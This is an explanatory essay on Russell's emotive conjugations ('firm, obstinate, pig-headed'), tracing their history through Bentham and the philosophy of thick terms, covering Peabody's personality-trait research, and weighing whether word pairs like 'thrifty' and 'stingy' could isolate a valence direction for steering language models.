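# Emotive conjugations such as firm, obstinate and pig-headed as word pairs for steering language models

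## Russell's conjugations and the experiment they suggest

An emotive conjugation, also called a Russell conjugation, is a set of words or phrases, usually three, that seem to describe the same conduct with decreasing approval. The standard example comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell: "I am firm; you are obstinate; he is a pig-headed fool." The joke imitates the way a school grammar book lists the forms of a verb (I am, you are, he is). It works because readers recognise the habit of describing oneself more kindly than others.

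These sets might be useful in research on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers, and researchers can do arithmetic on those lists. If "thrifty" and "stingy" describe the same behaviour and differ only in approval, then subtracting the numbers for "stingy" from those for "thrifty" should leave only approval. Adding that difference back in while the model runs might then make it describe a stingy person as thrifty. Nobody appears to have published this experiment with emotive conjugations, though researchers have run similar ones. Its success would depend heavily on whether the two words do describe the same behaviour.

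### The broadcast and the competition

Russell made the joke in the 26 April 1948 broadcast of *The Brains Trust*, a BBC radio programme in which a panel answered listeners' questions. The programme began in January 1941, and Russell first appeared on it in October 1944, after returning from America. In *Recent Acquisitions*, an inventory of papers at the Russell Archives in Canada, Turcon (1996) lists eight questions from the broadcast's transcript. "Strong character?" is the only one for which Turcon notes that Russell's reply later appeared in print. That makes it the most likely prompt for a remark about firmness and pig-headedness, although "Suffer fools gladly?" was also on the list.

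The *New Statesman and Nation*, a socialist London weekly that regularly ran epigram and limerick competitions, then asked readers to invent more. Time magazine reported shortly afterwards that the contest had drawn 650 entries, and described Russell's line as the conjugation of an "irregular verb". The weekly printed the results together with Russell's original, and the quotation site WIST (2004) dates them to 15 May 1948.

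Good entries from the competition have since been misattributed to Russell. One is "I am sparkling; you are unusually talkative; he is drunk", which Time printed as one of the winners. Two more triads are often attributed to Russell. One runs from "righteously indignant" through "annoyed" to "making a fuss over nothing", and the other starts with having "reconsidered the matter" and ends with having "gone back on his word". Jed Hartman, in *Emotive conjugations* (2011), thinks that both also came from the competition but cites no printed list, so this is only probable.

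WIST notes that Russell's original is also sometimes credited to the British journalist Katharine Whitehorn. In Harvard Magazine's *Quotation Q and A* (2010), a reader named Vann McGee asked where the saying came from, quoting a version with "stubborn" and "mule-headed", and suspected that Russell's authorship might be only a rumour. Russell did originate the saying, but the firm, obstinate and pig-headed triad is the only one that can safely be credited to him.

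Later retellings also attribute to Russell the claim that the human mind always asks, "What is the social consequence of accepting the facts as they are?" Eric Weinstein wrote that sentence in *Russell Conjugation* (2017), an essay on the website Edge, as a statement of the principle behind the device, not as a quotation. More relevant here, Weinstein divides a word's meaning into factual content and emotional content, and argues that ordinary talk of synonyms confuses the two. On this view, "whistle-blower" and "snitch" would be synonyms in content and antonyms in emotion. Weinstein also proposed a computer program that would expose slant in news stories by checking them against a look-up table of such words. Both the table and the steering experiment require the words in each set to have the same factual content.

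### Bentham's three columns

Russell was thinking along these lines well before 1948, and he credited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. In *Marriage and Morals* (1929), he advises anyone who wants to think clearly about ethics to do as Bentham did and list words of praise, blame and neutral description for each human desire. Russell's own example is an emotive conjugation without the second person: "What we do ourselves is 'gallantry'; what others do is 'fornication'."

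Bentham, in *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), sorted the names of motives into neutral, "eulogistic" (approving) and "dyslogistic" (disapproving). In the entry for wealth, the approving names include "thrift", "thriftiness", "economy" and "frugality", and the disapproving ones include "stinginess", "parsimony" and "miserliness". For the neutral column Bentham found no single word, only long phrases about desiring the means of subsistence or fearing poverty. An experimenter could subtract a neutral word from "thrifty" to isolate approval, but without such a word the obvious comparison is between the approving word and the disapproving one.

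Bentham had tried out the scheme decades earlier, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which was printed in 1780 and published in 1789. There he gives the desire for money the neutral name "pecuniary interest". If you kill a man's adversary for money, he writes, people call your motive lucre and find it abominable, but if you plough the man's field for money, they call it industry. Bentham insists that the motive is the same in both cases. The motive may be the same, but the conduct is different, so many of Bentham's triads can't be used as they stand. An experiment on "thrifty" and "stingy" needs two names for the same conduct, as in Russell's joke.

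Bentham gives an example, at least for money, of the same behaviour attracting both approving and disapproving names. He argues that people who would profit from a man's spending will naturally use disapproving names for his not spending, while those who would profit from his saving will use approving ones. An heir has reason to call a man "thrifty" when a shopkeeper calls the same man "stingy". Spending attracts both kinds of names for the same reason. Bentham also uses the motive of wealth to illustrate an abundance of both praise and blame, so it is a sensible place to look for word pairs.

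Such pairs are scarcer elsewhere. Bentham found no single approving word for the desire for food and drink, sexual desire, curiosity, the love of ease and several other motives, although Russell claimed that almost every word of blame has a synonym of praise. A phrase can stand in for the missing word, as in Russell's example of "love of the pleasures of the social board" for gluttony, but an eight-word phrase is awkward to compare with a single word in a model that processes text word by word.

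Bentham also explained how a word comes to carry a judgment. In his explanatory notes, Bentham wrote that a name of praise or blame has its proper meaning and "in addition" the meaning of a whole proposition expressing approval or disapproval. Calling someone stingy therefore makes two statements, that he spends little and that this is bad, with the second hidden inside the first. Bentham thought a hidden judgment was more persuasive than an open one, because a hearer tends to accept it along with the name. On this account, a word's meaning is a sum, so the judgment can be subtracted from it. Bentham was writing about what words mean to people, and whether the numbers a computer uses to represent those words have the same structure is a separate question.

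### From words to numbers

The *description* in a word is the information it conveys about its object, apart from whether that is good or bad. "Thrifty" and "stingy" both seem to describe somebody who parts with little money. The *evaluation* is the approval or disapproval the word conveys, which is approval for "thrifty" and disapproval for "stingy". Philosophers use *thick term* for a word that both describes and evaluates, unlike "good" and "bad", which evaluate but describe almost nothing. Researchers who treat evaluation as a quantity call it *valence*, and might score "stingy" below "careful with money" and "miserly" lower still.

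A *minimal pair* is two inputs meant to differ in only one property. "My aunt is thrifty" and "My aunt is stingy" are a fair attempt at one. Russell's line as spoken is a poor attempt, because the pronoun and verb change between members and the last member adds the word "fool". To use it, one would have to put the adjectives into a single frame, as in "she is firm", "she is obstinate" and "she is pig-headed". Even the two sentences about the aunt differ in more than approval. The adjectives are spelled differently, they may not be equally common in print, and one may belong to more formal writing than the other, and a model can pick up all of these differences.

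A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds an *activation* for each word position, which is a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The activation at "thrifty" depends on that word and the words before it, so it differs somewhat between a sentence about an aunt and a sentence about a government. Such a list is called a vector, and it can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The *difference vector* for the pair (the activation for "thrifty" minus the activation for "stingy") is then an arrow from the stingy point to the thrifty point.

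A vector's *direction* is the way it points, regardless of its length. A *valence direction* is one meant to track evaluation across many different words, and researchers often compute it by averaging difference vectors from many word pairs. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a vector to a model's activations while the model runs, in order to change its output. A larger multiple changes the activations more, and a negative one changes them in the opposite direction. An experimenter could feed in "My aunt is stingy", add the difference vector at the last word, and see whether the model's continuation describes her favorably or unfavorably.

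### The subtraction argument

With these terms, the case for the experiment takes only a few steps. Each step is a claim that researchers can check, and they can do most of the checking before steering a model.

1. *"Thrifty" and "stingy" share a description.* The way to test this is to look for people whom one word fits and the other does not, to build sets of four words in which description and evaluation vary separately, and to ask human readers what each word implies about a person.
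2. *They differ in evaluation.* Readers' ratings of how positive or negative each word is will settle this, and it is the least doubtful step.
3. *The model's activations reflect description and evaluation roughly additively.* That is, the activation for each word comes close to a part for the description plus a part for the evaluation. Attempts to split word vectors (an older technique, with one fixed list of numbers per word) into two such parts bear on this, and so does a comparison of difference vectors from many pairs inside a language model.
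4. *So subtraction cancels the description and leaves the evaluation.* This is the conclusion, and the test of it is to steer with the result, above all on words that played no part in computing it.

Written out, with *d* for the shared description, the cancelling looks like this:

activation("thrifty") = *d* + approval

activation("stingy") = *d* + disapproval

difference = approval − disapproval

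The surrounding sentence's contribution cancels in the same way if the sentence is the same for both words and its contribution is also additive. Differences in spelling and frequency do not cancel within a single pair, but averaging over many pairs may remove them if they vary randomly from one pair to the next.

A toy example shows where the argument can go wrong. Suppose a model represents each word with three numbers, which measure how little the person spends, how far the person considers other people's needs, and how much approval the word expresses. If "thrifty" is (4, 0, 2) and "stingy" is (4, 0, −3), the difference is (0, 0, 5), which is pure evaluation. But if "stingy" also implies some disregard for others, its numbers are really (4, −3, −3), and the difference becomes (0, 3, 5). The 3 is *descriptive residue*, a difference in description left over in a vector that was meant to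 carry evaluation alone. The numbers in a real activation, unlike these, have no labels, so nobody can read the residue directly from them.

Steering on the original pair will not reveal the residue either. Adding (0, 3, 5) to the "stingy" of the second case gives (4, 0, 2), which is "thrifty", because adding back a difference always restores the original word, whatever the difference contains. Turning "stingy" into "thrifty" this way would show that the model responds to the vector, but not whether the vector is evaluation. Adding the vector to a different word, such as "obstinate", would test that. A vector of pure evaluation should push "obstinate" towards "firm", while one that contains the residue should also push it towards some consideration for others.

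Additivity likewise can't be tested with a single pair, because the common part can always be called "description" and the rest "evaluation", and no measurement could show those labels to be wrong. The claim becomes testable only when it requires the step from "stingy" to "thrifty" to resemble the step from "obstinate" to "firm". The two steps could easily differ, since approval of how someone handles money may not look much like approval of how someone argues, either in a model or in a person's mind.

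Even a good resemblance would leave one problem that averaging cannot remove. Averaging shrinks a residue that differs from pair to pair, but it preserves one that every pair shares, which would then look like part of the evaluation. Bentham's notes suggest a candidate for such a shared residue. The first reason he lists for people's disapproval of a desire is that it is supposedly excessive, and his examples include the love of wealth. If "stingy" means spending *too* little and "obstinate" means yielding *too* seldom, then the words of blame share a descriptive element that the words of praise lack.

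## Whether the words of a pair describe the same thing

One way to compare what two words describe is to swap them in a sentence. If "thrifty" and "stingy" differ only in evaluation, then "My aunt is stingy" should be less flattering than "My aunt is thrifty", but both sentences should be true given the same facts about her. Some pairs behave this way, but most of the pairs that Russell's joke brings to mind don't, for reasons that vary from pair to pair.

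### Swapping the words and denying one of them

"Dog" and "cur" are a good candidate for a pair whose words describe the same thing. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, quotes the German logician Gottlob Frege's comparison of "This dog howled the whole night" with "This cur howled the whole night". Frege held that both sentences express the same thought. "Cur" adds only what he called colouring, a part of a word's meaning that makes no difference to whether a sentence is true. Both sentences are true if the animal howled all night and false if it didn't, whatever anybody thinks of the animal.

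Even this pair isn't perfect. Frege connected "cur" with the idea of an unkempt dog, and many people would hesitate to call a groomed poodle a cur. His other example in the same passage, "walk", "stroll" and "saunter", is worse. Somebody who is late for a train walks to the platform and doesn't saunter there, yet Frege thought a poet could exchange these words without altering the thought. It is easy to mistake a more specific word, such as "saunter", for the same description in a different tone.

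Whether two words can be swapped also depends on the sentence around them. Frege believed that words with the same sense can replace each other in reports of what people believe. Sander points out that this fits badly with Frege's view that "dog" and "cur" have the same sense, because "Ann believes that dogs are adorable" can be true while "Ann believes that curs are adorable" seems false. A researcher checking a pair should therefore swap the words in plain statements about conduct, since a swap in a belief report may make it false even when both words describe the same thing.

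Another test is to assert one word of a pair and deny the other. "She is firm but not obstinate" makes sense, as do "thrifty but not stingy" and "brave but not reckless", whereas "He is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" contradicts itself. If "firm" and "obstinate" described the same thing, and "not" denied only the description, "She is firm but not obstinate" would contradict itself too.

"Firm but not obstinate" can be consistent even if both words describe the same conduct, so the phrase doesn't prove that their descriptions differ. On Bentham's account, calling somebody "obstinate" means that she seldom yields and that this is bad. A speaker who calls her "firm but not obstinate" may be denying only that this is bad. People also use "not" to reject a word while accepting the fact, as when an owner protests, "He's not a cur, he's a dog."

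The linguistic evidence is mixed on whether negating a word also negates its evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a survey of the field, notes that it sounds contradictory to call an act cruel "and not bad in any way", which suggests that badness is part of what a speaker asserts with the word. But the survey also describes people who reject the sexual morality behind the word "chaste". They are equally reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, to say that she isn't, and to ask whether she is. If approval were simply part of what a speaker asserts with "chaste", they should be comfortable avoiding it by saying that she isn't chaste.

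A better test has one fair-minded speaker describe two people. Suppose a headteacher calls Ann firm but not obstinate, and Ben obstinate but not firm. If the words share a description, then Ann and Ben are doing the same thing, and the headteacher approves of it in Ann and disapproves of it in Ben. A biased headteacher might do that, and Russell's joke is about this bias. A fair one needs a reason, which will be some difference between Ann and Ben, perhaps that Ann held out against whining while Ben held out against evidence. Bentham's heir and shopkeeper can't provide this test, because they are two speakers with opposite interests describing one man.

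### Three pairs, case by case

Suppose two surgeons keep refusing to operate while their patients' families plead with them. One has a scan showing that the operation would kill the patient. The other has just received a scan showing that it would save the patient's life. Both are equally unyielding, but most people would call the first firm and the second obstinate. Unlike "firm", "obstinate" suggests that a person persists despite good reasons to give way.

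Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, find a similar structure in "integrity", which is, roughly, sticking to one's ideals and projects despite temptation. A man who keeps building his beer-mat collection while Nazism rises around him doesn't show integrity, because his goal isn't important enough. They also imagine a pope who keeps to traditional teaching on homosexuality and the ordination of women despite calls for change. Supporters of the teaching may say he has integrity, but its opponents won't. If the two sides called him "firm" and "obstinate" instead, they would still be disagreeing about the teaching, not about how often he gives way.

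The difference vector for "firm" and "obstinate" may contain information about who has the better argument. Adding it to a model's activations might make the model describe a person as correct or well informed, when the experimenter wanted only a more favourable description.

"Thrifty" and "stingy" differ more clearly in what they describe. "Thrifty" concerns how carefully people use their own money, and "stingy" concerns what they withhold from others, so each word fits some people whom the other does not. An aunt who patches her coats, reuses envelopes and gives a third of her income to a food bank is thrifty but not stingy. A man who buys himself expensive wine but never tips a waiter or lends a friend the bus fare is stingy but not thrifty.

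An example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fits this diagnosis. "Frugal" normally expresses approval, but it is a criticism of someone whose "main job is dispensing hospitality". The host saves at the guests' expense, so the same word no longer expresses approval. An experimenter who uses "frugal" in sentences about hosts will therefore measure a different evaluation from one who uses it in sentences about students.

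Unlike "thrifty", "stingy" implies some disregard for others, as in the toy example with three numbers. The words can look like synonyms because people who spend little often give little too, so Bentham's heir and shopkeeper can still disagree about one man. "Miserly" would be a slightly better partner for "thrifty", because a miser may also spend little on himself, for example by going without heating.

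Whether someone is "brave" or "reckless" depends on how much the risk achieves, not on how large it is, as Elstein and Hurka's examples show. They count the Spartan soldiers' stand at Thermopylae as courageous, although the soldiers died. Somebody who refuses to hand a robber a nickel at the risk of being killed is foolhardy. Both put their lives at stake, but the Spartans were defending Greek civilisation against a Persian invasion and the robber's victim is defending five cents. A cyclist without lights on a quiet street runs a far smaller risk than either, and is still reckless.

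Elstein and Hurka analyse a courageous act as a good act in which somebody accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the harm. People who disagree about the value of those goods will therefore disagree about whether the act is courageous. Elstein and Hurka imagine a woman who sacrifices her career for a purely symbolic protest against her company. Those who think symbolic acts have value in themselves may call her courageous, while those who care only about results will call her foolhardy.

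Aristotle treated courage as a middle state between cowardice and rashness. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he also described a difference between brave and rash people that an observer could record without judging anyone. He wrote that rash people are eager before danger arrives but draw back once they are in it, while brave people are calm beforehand and keen once it comes.

"Reckless" also covers risks to other people. A fund manager can be reckless with clients' savings at no personal risk, but courage seems to require some risk to the agent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Brave" and "reckless" may therefore also differ in who bears the danger. "Foolhardy" largely avoids that problem, since foolhardy people usually endanger themselves.

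### What else changes in Russell's triad

The three parts of Russell's line differ in several ways that have nothing to do with good or bad reasons. Putting the adjectives into the same frame, "she is ...", removes only some of these differences.

| Difference | In Russell's line | With one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical person | The speaker, then the listener, then an absent man | Disappears |
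| Added noun | Only the last member contains "fool" | Disappears |
| Strength | "Obstinate" is a criticism, "pig-headed fool" an insult | Shrinks, but remains |
| Register | "Obstinate" suits a school report, "pig-headed" a quarrel | Remains |
| Imagery | Only "pig-headed" compares somebody to an animal | Remains |
| Other meanings | "Firm" also describes mattresses and handshakes | Shrinks, because the sentence is about a person |
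| Length | "Pig-headed" is a compound, the others are single words | Remains |

The word "fool" is the biggest problem because it adds a description of its own. A brilliant physicist can be pig-headed without being a fool. Grammatical person is nearly as big a problem. People talk about themselves differently from how they talk about absent men, so a difference vector taken from the original line could consist largely of the contrast between "I" and "he".

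Strength is part of the evaluation, so an experimenter who wants to measure valence doesn't want to remove it. But in this triad a stronger evaluation comes with a ruder word, so a vector meant to make a description kinder could also make it more formal.

### Whether anybody can state the shared description

A defender of the subtraction could reply that these pairs are just badly matched, and that a more careful search would find two words that share the same description. But philosophers disagree about whether thick terms, which both describe and evaluate, contain a description separate from the evaluation.

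In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that at least some pairs of expressions describe the same thing. In his example, a man refers to Miss Jones, aged 59, as an "old maid". He means only to describe her, but she takes offence. He could have described her equally well as an "elderly spinster", with less risk of seeming contemptuous. Stevenson holds that the two phrases differ only in emotive meaning, which is a word's tendency, acquired through its history, to produce feelings in people.

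Stevenson and the English philosopher R. M. Hare extended this approach to thick terms. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* summarises their analysis, which for "stingy" would go like this:

1. A stingy person has certain qualities, A, B and C, and somebody can state them in purely descriptive words.
2. A speaker who calls a person stingy attributes those qualities and disapproves of the person because of them.
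3. Another speaker can attribute the same qualities without disapproving.

One can therefore remove the disapproval and keep the description. If a speaker disapproves of people *because of* A, B and C, they should disapprove of everybody who has those qualities. This is why the headteacher needs a difference between Ann and Ben.

An exchange between Hare and the philosopher Philippa Foot supports the third step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot argued in 1958 that nobody can consistently accept that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect and deny that it is rude. If so, accepting a plain description already commits a speaker to a criticism. The standard reply, modelled on one that Hare gave in 1963, applies the same reasoning to "lewd", so that anybody who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to condemn it as lewd. But plenty of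 people accept that description without condemning the dance, so for them, at least, the disapproval is separate from the description.

The reply doesn't show that "overt sexual display" is a complete description of "lewd", though. People who use the word in earnest apply it only to displays that go too far, and "too far" isn't a neutral phrase. So the doubtful step in the analysis is the first, which assumes that somebody can state the qualities in purely descriptive words.

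Stevenson also says that no two words have quite the same emotive meaning. Even if subtraction cancels the description perfectly in every pair, it could therefore leave a different attitude each time, such as contempt for the stingy and exasperation with the obstinate. An average of those attitudes might not closely resemble any of them.

John McDowell attacked the idea of a separate neutral description in a 1981 essay. His argument concerns evaluative words in general, and for "stingy" it has two premises:

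1. If "stingy" were a neutral description plus disapproval, and the description fitted exactly the people whom competent speakers call stingy, then somebody could learn whom to call stingy from the description alone, without understanding why anybody minds.
2. Nobody could learn that, at least not well enough to apply the word correctly to new cases.

So "stingy" does not divide in that way. To support the second premise, McDowell describes an outsider who tries to predict how a close-knit community uses the name of some virtue. The outsider need not share the community's admiration for it, but McDowell thinks the outsider will not succeed "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration" (quoted in Elstein and Hurka).

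Someone who has learned, for example, that "stingy" means "gives little" will wrongly apply it to a poor man who gives what he can. They also will not expect people to call a teacher stingy with praise, or a rich host stingy for serving each guest one small potato. The teacher and the host have little in common except that each gave less than others could fairly expect.

Williams took up McDowell's point in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), which introduced the label "thick". He argues that there is no reason to expect every thick word to have a neutral counterpart that picks out the same things, because the interest behind a word determines how people extend it to new cases. He is answering the view that a word's descriptive content guides its use and a "prescriptive flag" is attached to it, which would imply that one could always invent such a counterpart by leaving off the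 flag. An observer can learn to follow and predict the usage without sharing the values, but only by imagining what the point of the word is for those who use it.

That is a more cautious claim than saying that no neutral equivalent ever exists, but the premise about learning can be challenged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a neutral description might match a word's use exactly without being part of its meaning, just as "H₂O" matches "water" although people used "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry. An outsider might then learn the pattern from examples. McDowell's followers have to make the much bolder claim that the things people call stingy have no neutral similarity that an outsider could recognize.

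A language model learns to use "stingy" quite well, though it has never resented anyone for being stingy. This doesn't tell us whether it could have learned the word from neutral descriptions of behaviour alone, because the text it learns from is full of evaluation, with people complaining, gossiping and giving thanks.

Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can apply the important thick terms without making some evaluations, but they reject McDowell's conclusion. In their view, McDowell has refuted only the crudest version of the analysis, in which the description alone determines whether the term applies in every case. They suggest two better versions.

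In one of them, the description is partly open. It names a general type of quality, and which qualities of that type count depends on evaluation. Their example of a selfish act is close to "stingy". The word applies only to acts that somehow favour the agent's own happiness over other people's, but the description leaves open how much favouring is wrong. A strict impartialist will think it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for somebody else. A person who thinks that everyone may give their own interests some extra weight will disagree, but will accept that choosing 10 over 1,000 is selfish. They mean the same thing by "selfish" and disagree about which acts it applies to.

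Jonathan Dancy, another critic of the separate description, objects that any amount of descriptive meaning could be the whole meaning of some neutral word. Elstein and Hurka agree, but reply that it would be the wrong word. The description in "distributively just", for instance, applies to all distributions, and no one thinks all distributions are just.

On their approach, "firm" in Russell's pair would mean that a person is good because of some unspecified quality to do with resisting persuasion, and "obstinate" would mean that a person is bad because of some such quality. The stated description is identical, as the subtraction requires. But the two words still apply to different people, because the qualities that make resistance good are not the ones that make it bad.

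If a model's activations for two words reflected only their definitions, subtracting one from the other would cancel the description the words share. But a model learns words from their use, and "obstinate" will have appeared in its training text mostly in stories about people who ignore good advice. Its activation for the word probably carries some trace of those stories, which the subtraction won't remove.

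The other version includes an evaluation in the description, as in the analysis of courage. "Courageous" evaluates the act as a whole, and it also requires the act to serve goods that outweigh the harm. Elstein and Hurka use this version to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that no description captures cruelty. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and somebody who debauches a young person to stop their great talent from developing can be cruel without causing any obvious pain. They reply that cruelty is causing something *bad*, out of a desire for it or with indifference to it, which can include wasting a talent because that is bad even if it causes no pain.

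This is a convincing defence of the analysis, but it adds to the problem with subtracting one word's vector from the other's. If "brave" requires that the good outweighs the harm and "foolhardy" requires the opposite, then the two words express different evaluations of both the person and the person's goal. The difference vector would contain both differences. Adding it to another word's vector might make a model rate the goal more favourably, as well as the person's character.

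Philosophers who follow McDowell would say that the meanings of these words have no separate parts to cancel. The experiment could still work, because a model might represent a word approximately as a sum even if its meaning isn't a sum. But if these philosophers are right, what the words mean couldn't justify the subtraction.

### Whether the negative word means "too much"

On the excess reading, which Bentham's notes suggest, the negative word of a pair means more of something than is right. Elstein and Hurka, for example, define nepotism as preferring one's own children's happiness to strangers' more strongly than is appropriate. If a parent cares 20 times as much about a son's happiness as about a stranger's, someone who thinks the right ratio is 10 to 1 will call this nepotism, but someone who thinks it is 30 to 1 won't.

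Let *a* be the amount of some conduct and *r* the right amount in the circumstances. The positive word applies when *a* is about equal to *r*, and the negative word applies when *a* > *r*. Two people with different values of *r* can therefore use opposite words for the same conduct, as the heir and the shopkeeper do. But a person with a fixed *r* never uses both words for the same amount, which is why "firm but not obstinate" makes sense.

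The philosopher Allan Gibbard says that a "lewd" act goes beyond certain limits on sexual display, and that the speaker's values set those limits.

If the excess reading is right for a pair, putting "too" in front of the positive word should give something close to the negative one. "Too brave for her own good" is close to "foolhardy", as long as the risk is judged against what it might achieve. If only the size of the risk counted, the Spartans would be the most foolhardy of all. The excess reading doesn't fit a foolhardy fund manager who gambles with clients' savings, because nobody would call him too brave.

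"Too firm" is a less accurate definition of "obstinate". A teacher who is too firm is harsh with the pupils, while an obstinate teacher won't admit to a mistake on the blackboard. Obstinacy can still be defined as an excess if it means resisting argument more than is right, but resistance to argument is different from firmness towards children.

"Thrifty" and "stingy" don't lie on the same scale, so "stingy" doesn't mean "too thrifty". An aunt who is too thrifty washes out plastic bags until they leak, which wastes her time but keeps nothing from anybody. A stingy person withholds more from others than is right, but "thrifty" isn't the word for withholding the right amount.

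The excess could cause problems if it ended up in a valence direction, because only the "right" in "more than is right" is evaluative. Many words of blame mean too little of something. "Spineless", for example, describes a person who gives way too easily. A vector that had learned its evaluation from words like "obstinate" might contain a push towards yielding, and adding it to "spineless" could make the person described even weaker. Sets of four words could help test for this, since they can include faults of too much and of too little. The excess reading fits the three pairs very unevenly, which is mildly encouraging because averaging would dilute a component that only some of them have.

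### The pairs that come closest

Pairs that name the same category, such as "dog" and "cur" or "elderly spinster" and "old maid", come closest to a fixed description. Elstein and Hurka give the example of "Kraut", which describes somebody as German and adds contempt. We can tell whether a person is German without deciding whether the person behaved well. Political pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax" also belong here, since both phrases name the same tax.

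Pairs such as "dog" and "cur" seldom contrast praise with blame. "Dog" is neutral, and no everyday word for a dog expresses admiration. Subtracting "cur" from "dog" would at best isolate contempt for a kind of thing, which may not help turn a word of blame for somebody's conduct into a word of praise.

Among words for character, two words of blame usually come closer to describing the same thing than a word of praise and a word of blame do. In Russell's triad, "obstinate" and "pig-headed" both imply that a person resists good reasons, and "obstinate but not pig-headed" sounds like a quibble about degree. "Firm" and "obstinate" differ more in what they describe. But the experiment is about the difference between praise and blame, which separates "firm" from "obstinate", whereas "obstinate" and "pig-headed" differ mostly in strength and rudeness.

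For that step, "brave" and "foolhardy" are a better choice than "brave" and "reckless", and "thrifty" and "miserly" are better than "thrifty" and "stingy". An experimenter could also try describing the conduct before the word appears, so that both activations follow the same account of what happened, though this is a proposal and not a published method. One version might read, "Her brother repeated his offer, and she refused it for the fourth time. She was firm", and the other would replace "firm" with "obstinate". Some difference in what the words describe would probably remain, because a reader who sees "obstinate" may conclude that the brother's offer was good.

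## Sets of four words that vary description and evaluation separately

A single pair of words is not enough to separate evaluation from description. A second pair helps if its words differ in evaluation in the same way but describe the opposite behaviour. "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe people who hold on to money, while "generous" and "extravagant" describe people who part with it. If approval is the same in both pairs, the difference between "stingy" and "thrifty" should resemble the difference between "extravagant" and "generous".

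The psychologist Dean Peabody, of Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, began using such sets in 1967 to study how people judge personality. Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, illustrate the method with two of them:

| Description | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids risks | cautious | timid |
| Takes risks | bold | rash |
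| Holds on to money | thrifty | stingy |
| Parts with money | generous | extravagant |

Words in the same row are supposed to differ only in evaluation. A typical personality questionnaire asks people to place themselves between "cautious" and "rash", or between "bold" and "timid". These contrasts change description and evaluation together, so people who answer "cautious" may be reporting that they avoid risks, or just that they think well of themselves.

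### What people agree about

Peabody first used the sets to find out what people infer from a single trait word. Judges learned that a person was timid, for instance, and rated whether that person was more likely to be thrifty or extravagant. A judge who relied on evaluation alone would choose "extravagant", because timidity and extravagance are both faults, while one who relied on description would choose "thrifty", because timid and thrifty people both hold back.

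Peabody repeatedly found two descriptive dimensions when he analysed such ratings while controlling for evaluation. The first runs from "tight" to "loose", roughly how far people restrain their impulses, and includes the four money words. The second runs from "assertive" to "unassertive", with "bold" and "rash" at one end and "cautious" and "timid" at the other.

Most psychologists of the time thought that judgments of personality were mainly evaluative. Rosenberg and Olshan, and separately Felipe, published further evidence. In Felipe's study, people expected traits with similar descriptive meanings, such as "stingy" and "firm", to go together more often than traits that were only alike in being bad, such as "stingy" and "over-permissive". *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception* (Peabody, 1970) re-examined all this evidence and concluded that evaluation and description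 are about equally important in which traits people expect to find together. In judgments about single traits, description matters more if the traits are closely related in description, and its effect grows when people combine several traits.

If people's inferences depend on description about as much as on evaluation, a model trained on their writing probably represents a lot of description too. In the subtraction experiment, even a slight mismatch in what "thrifty" and "stingy" describe could then leave a sizeable descriptive component in the difference.

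In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) applied the method to a case close to Russell's joke, with whole peoples in place of "I" and "he". Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged their own group, each other, Americans and Japanese on 14 pairs of scales. A scale from "thrifty" to "extravagant" and one from "stingy" to "generous" would make a suitable pair.

Suppose one rater places a group 2 points towards "thrifty" and 1 point towards "stingy", and another places the same group 1 point towards "thrifty" and 2 points towards "stingy". Each rater's average is 1.5, so they agree that the group spends little. But subtracting the "stingy" score from the "thrifty" score gives +1 for the first rater and −1 for the second, so they disagree about whether that is good.

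The real raters behaved much like these two. The Filipino and Chinese raters disagreed in their evaluations of each other but tended to agree about each group's traits. They judged the Chinese to be tight and unassertive, the Japanese tight and assertive, the Filipinos looser and unassertive, and the Americans assertive with a mixture of tight and loose traits.

These are stereotypes, and two groups can agree on a false one. Groups can also disagree about description. In *Psychological Characteristics Of Russians*, Peabody and Shmelyov (1996) found that Russians judged their own people to be impulsive and expressive, but outsiders had not. Other evidence about Russian national character supported the Russians' judgment. So the method can detect disagreement about description, which makes the agreement in the Philippines more impressive.

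Individuals show a similar pattern. Saucier and colleagues compared how 361 Germans described themselves with how an acquaintance described them. The two descriptions had an average correlation of 0.56 on scales designed to be neutral in evaluation. The average was 0.52 for the "Big Five", a standard set of broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, which all mix description with evaluation, and 0.44 on scales that mostly measured how good or bad a person was in general. The neutral scales were less reliable than the others, which should have lowered their correlation, so the true gap is probably larger.

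People can therefore agree about what somebody is like but disagree about how good that is, and they can express both opinions with ordinary trait words. This supports the idea that description and evaluation are at least roughly separable. But a judge who considers both thrifty and stingy people broadly tight may still think the two groups treat their friends quite differently.

### Which words can form a set

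*Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (Peabody, 1984) says that Peabody's 1967 study used some of the trait words whose evaluation and description could be separated, and left out words for which this was difficult. The later study added words for achievement and for affiliation (how warmly people treat others). Ten undergraduates judged what they would infer from 120 trait words (30 new) on 55 scales (15 new).

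The dimensions that Peabody first got from the 55 scales mixed description with evaluation. Deliberately rotating them, which means choosing new axes through the same space, separated the two. So the method still worked after more difficult words were added, but the separation only appeared after the rotation.

Words for affiliation are hard to fit into these sets. A set built around "friendly" and "unfriendly" needs an approving word for unfriendly behaviour. "Reserved" is the obvious candidate, but plenty of reserved people are friendly. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) sorted the most important of their trait scales into six groups. They could pair four of the groups as opposites in description, but not affiliation or conscientiousness. Saucier and colleagues say that some traits probably can't be measured without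 evaluation.

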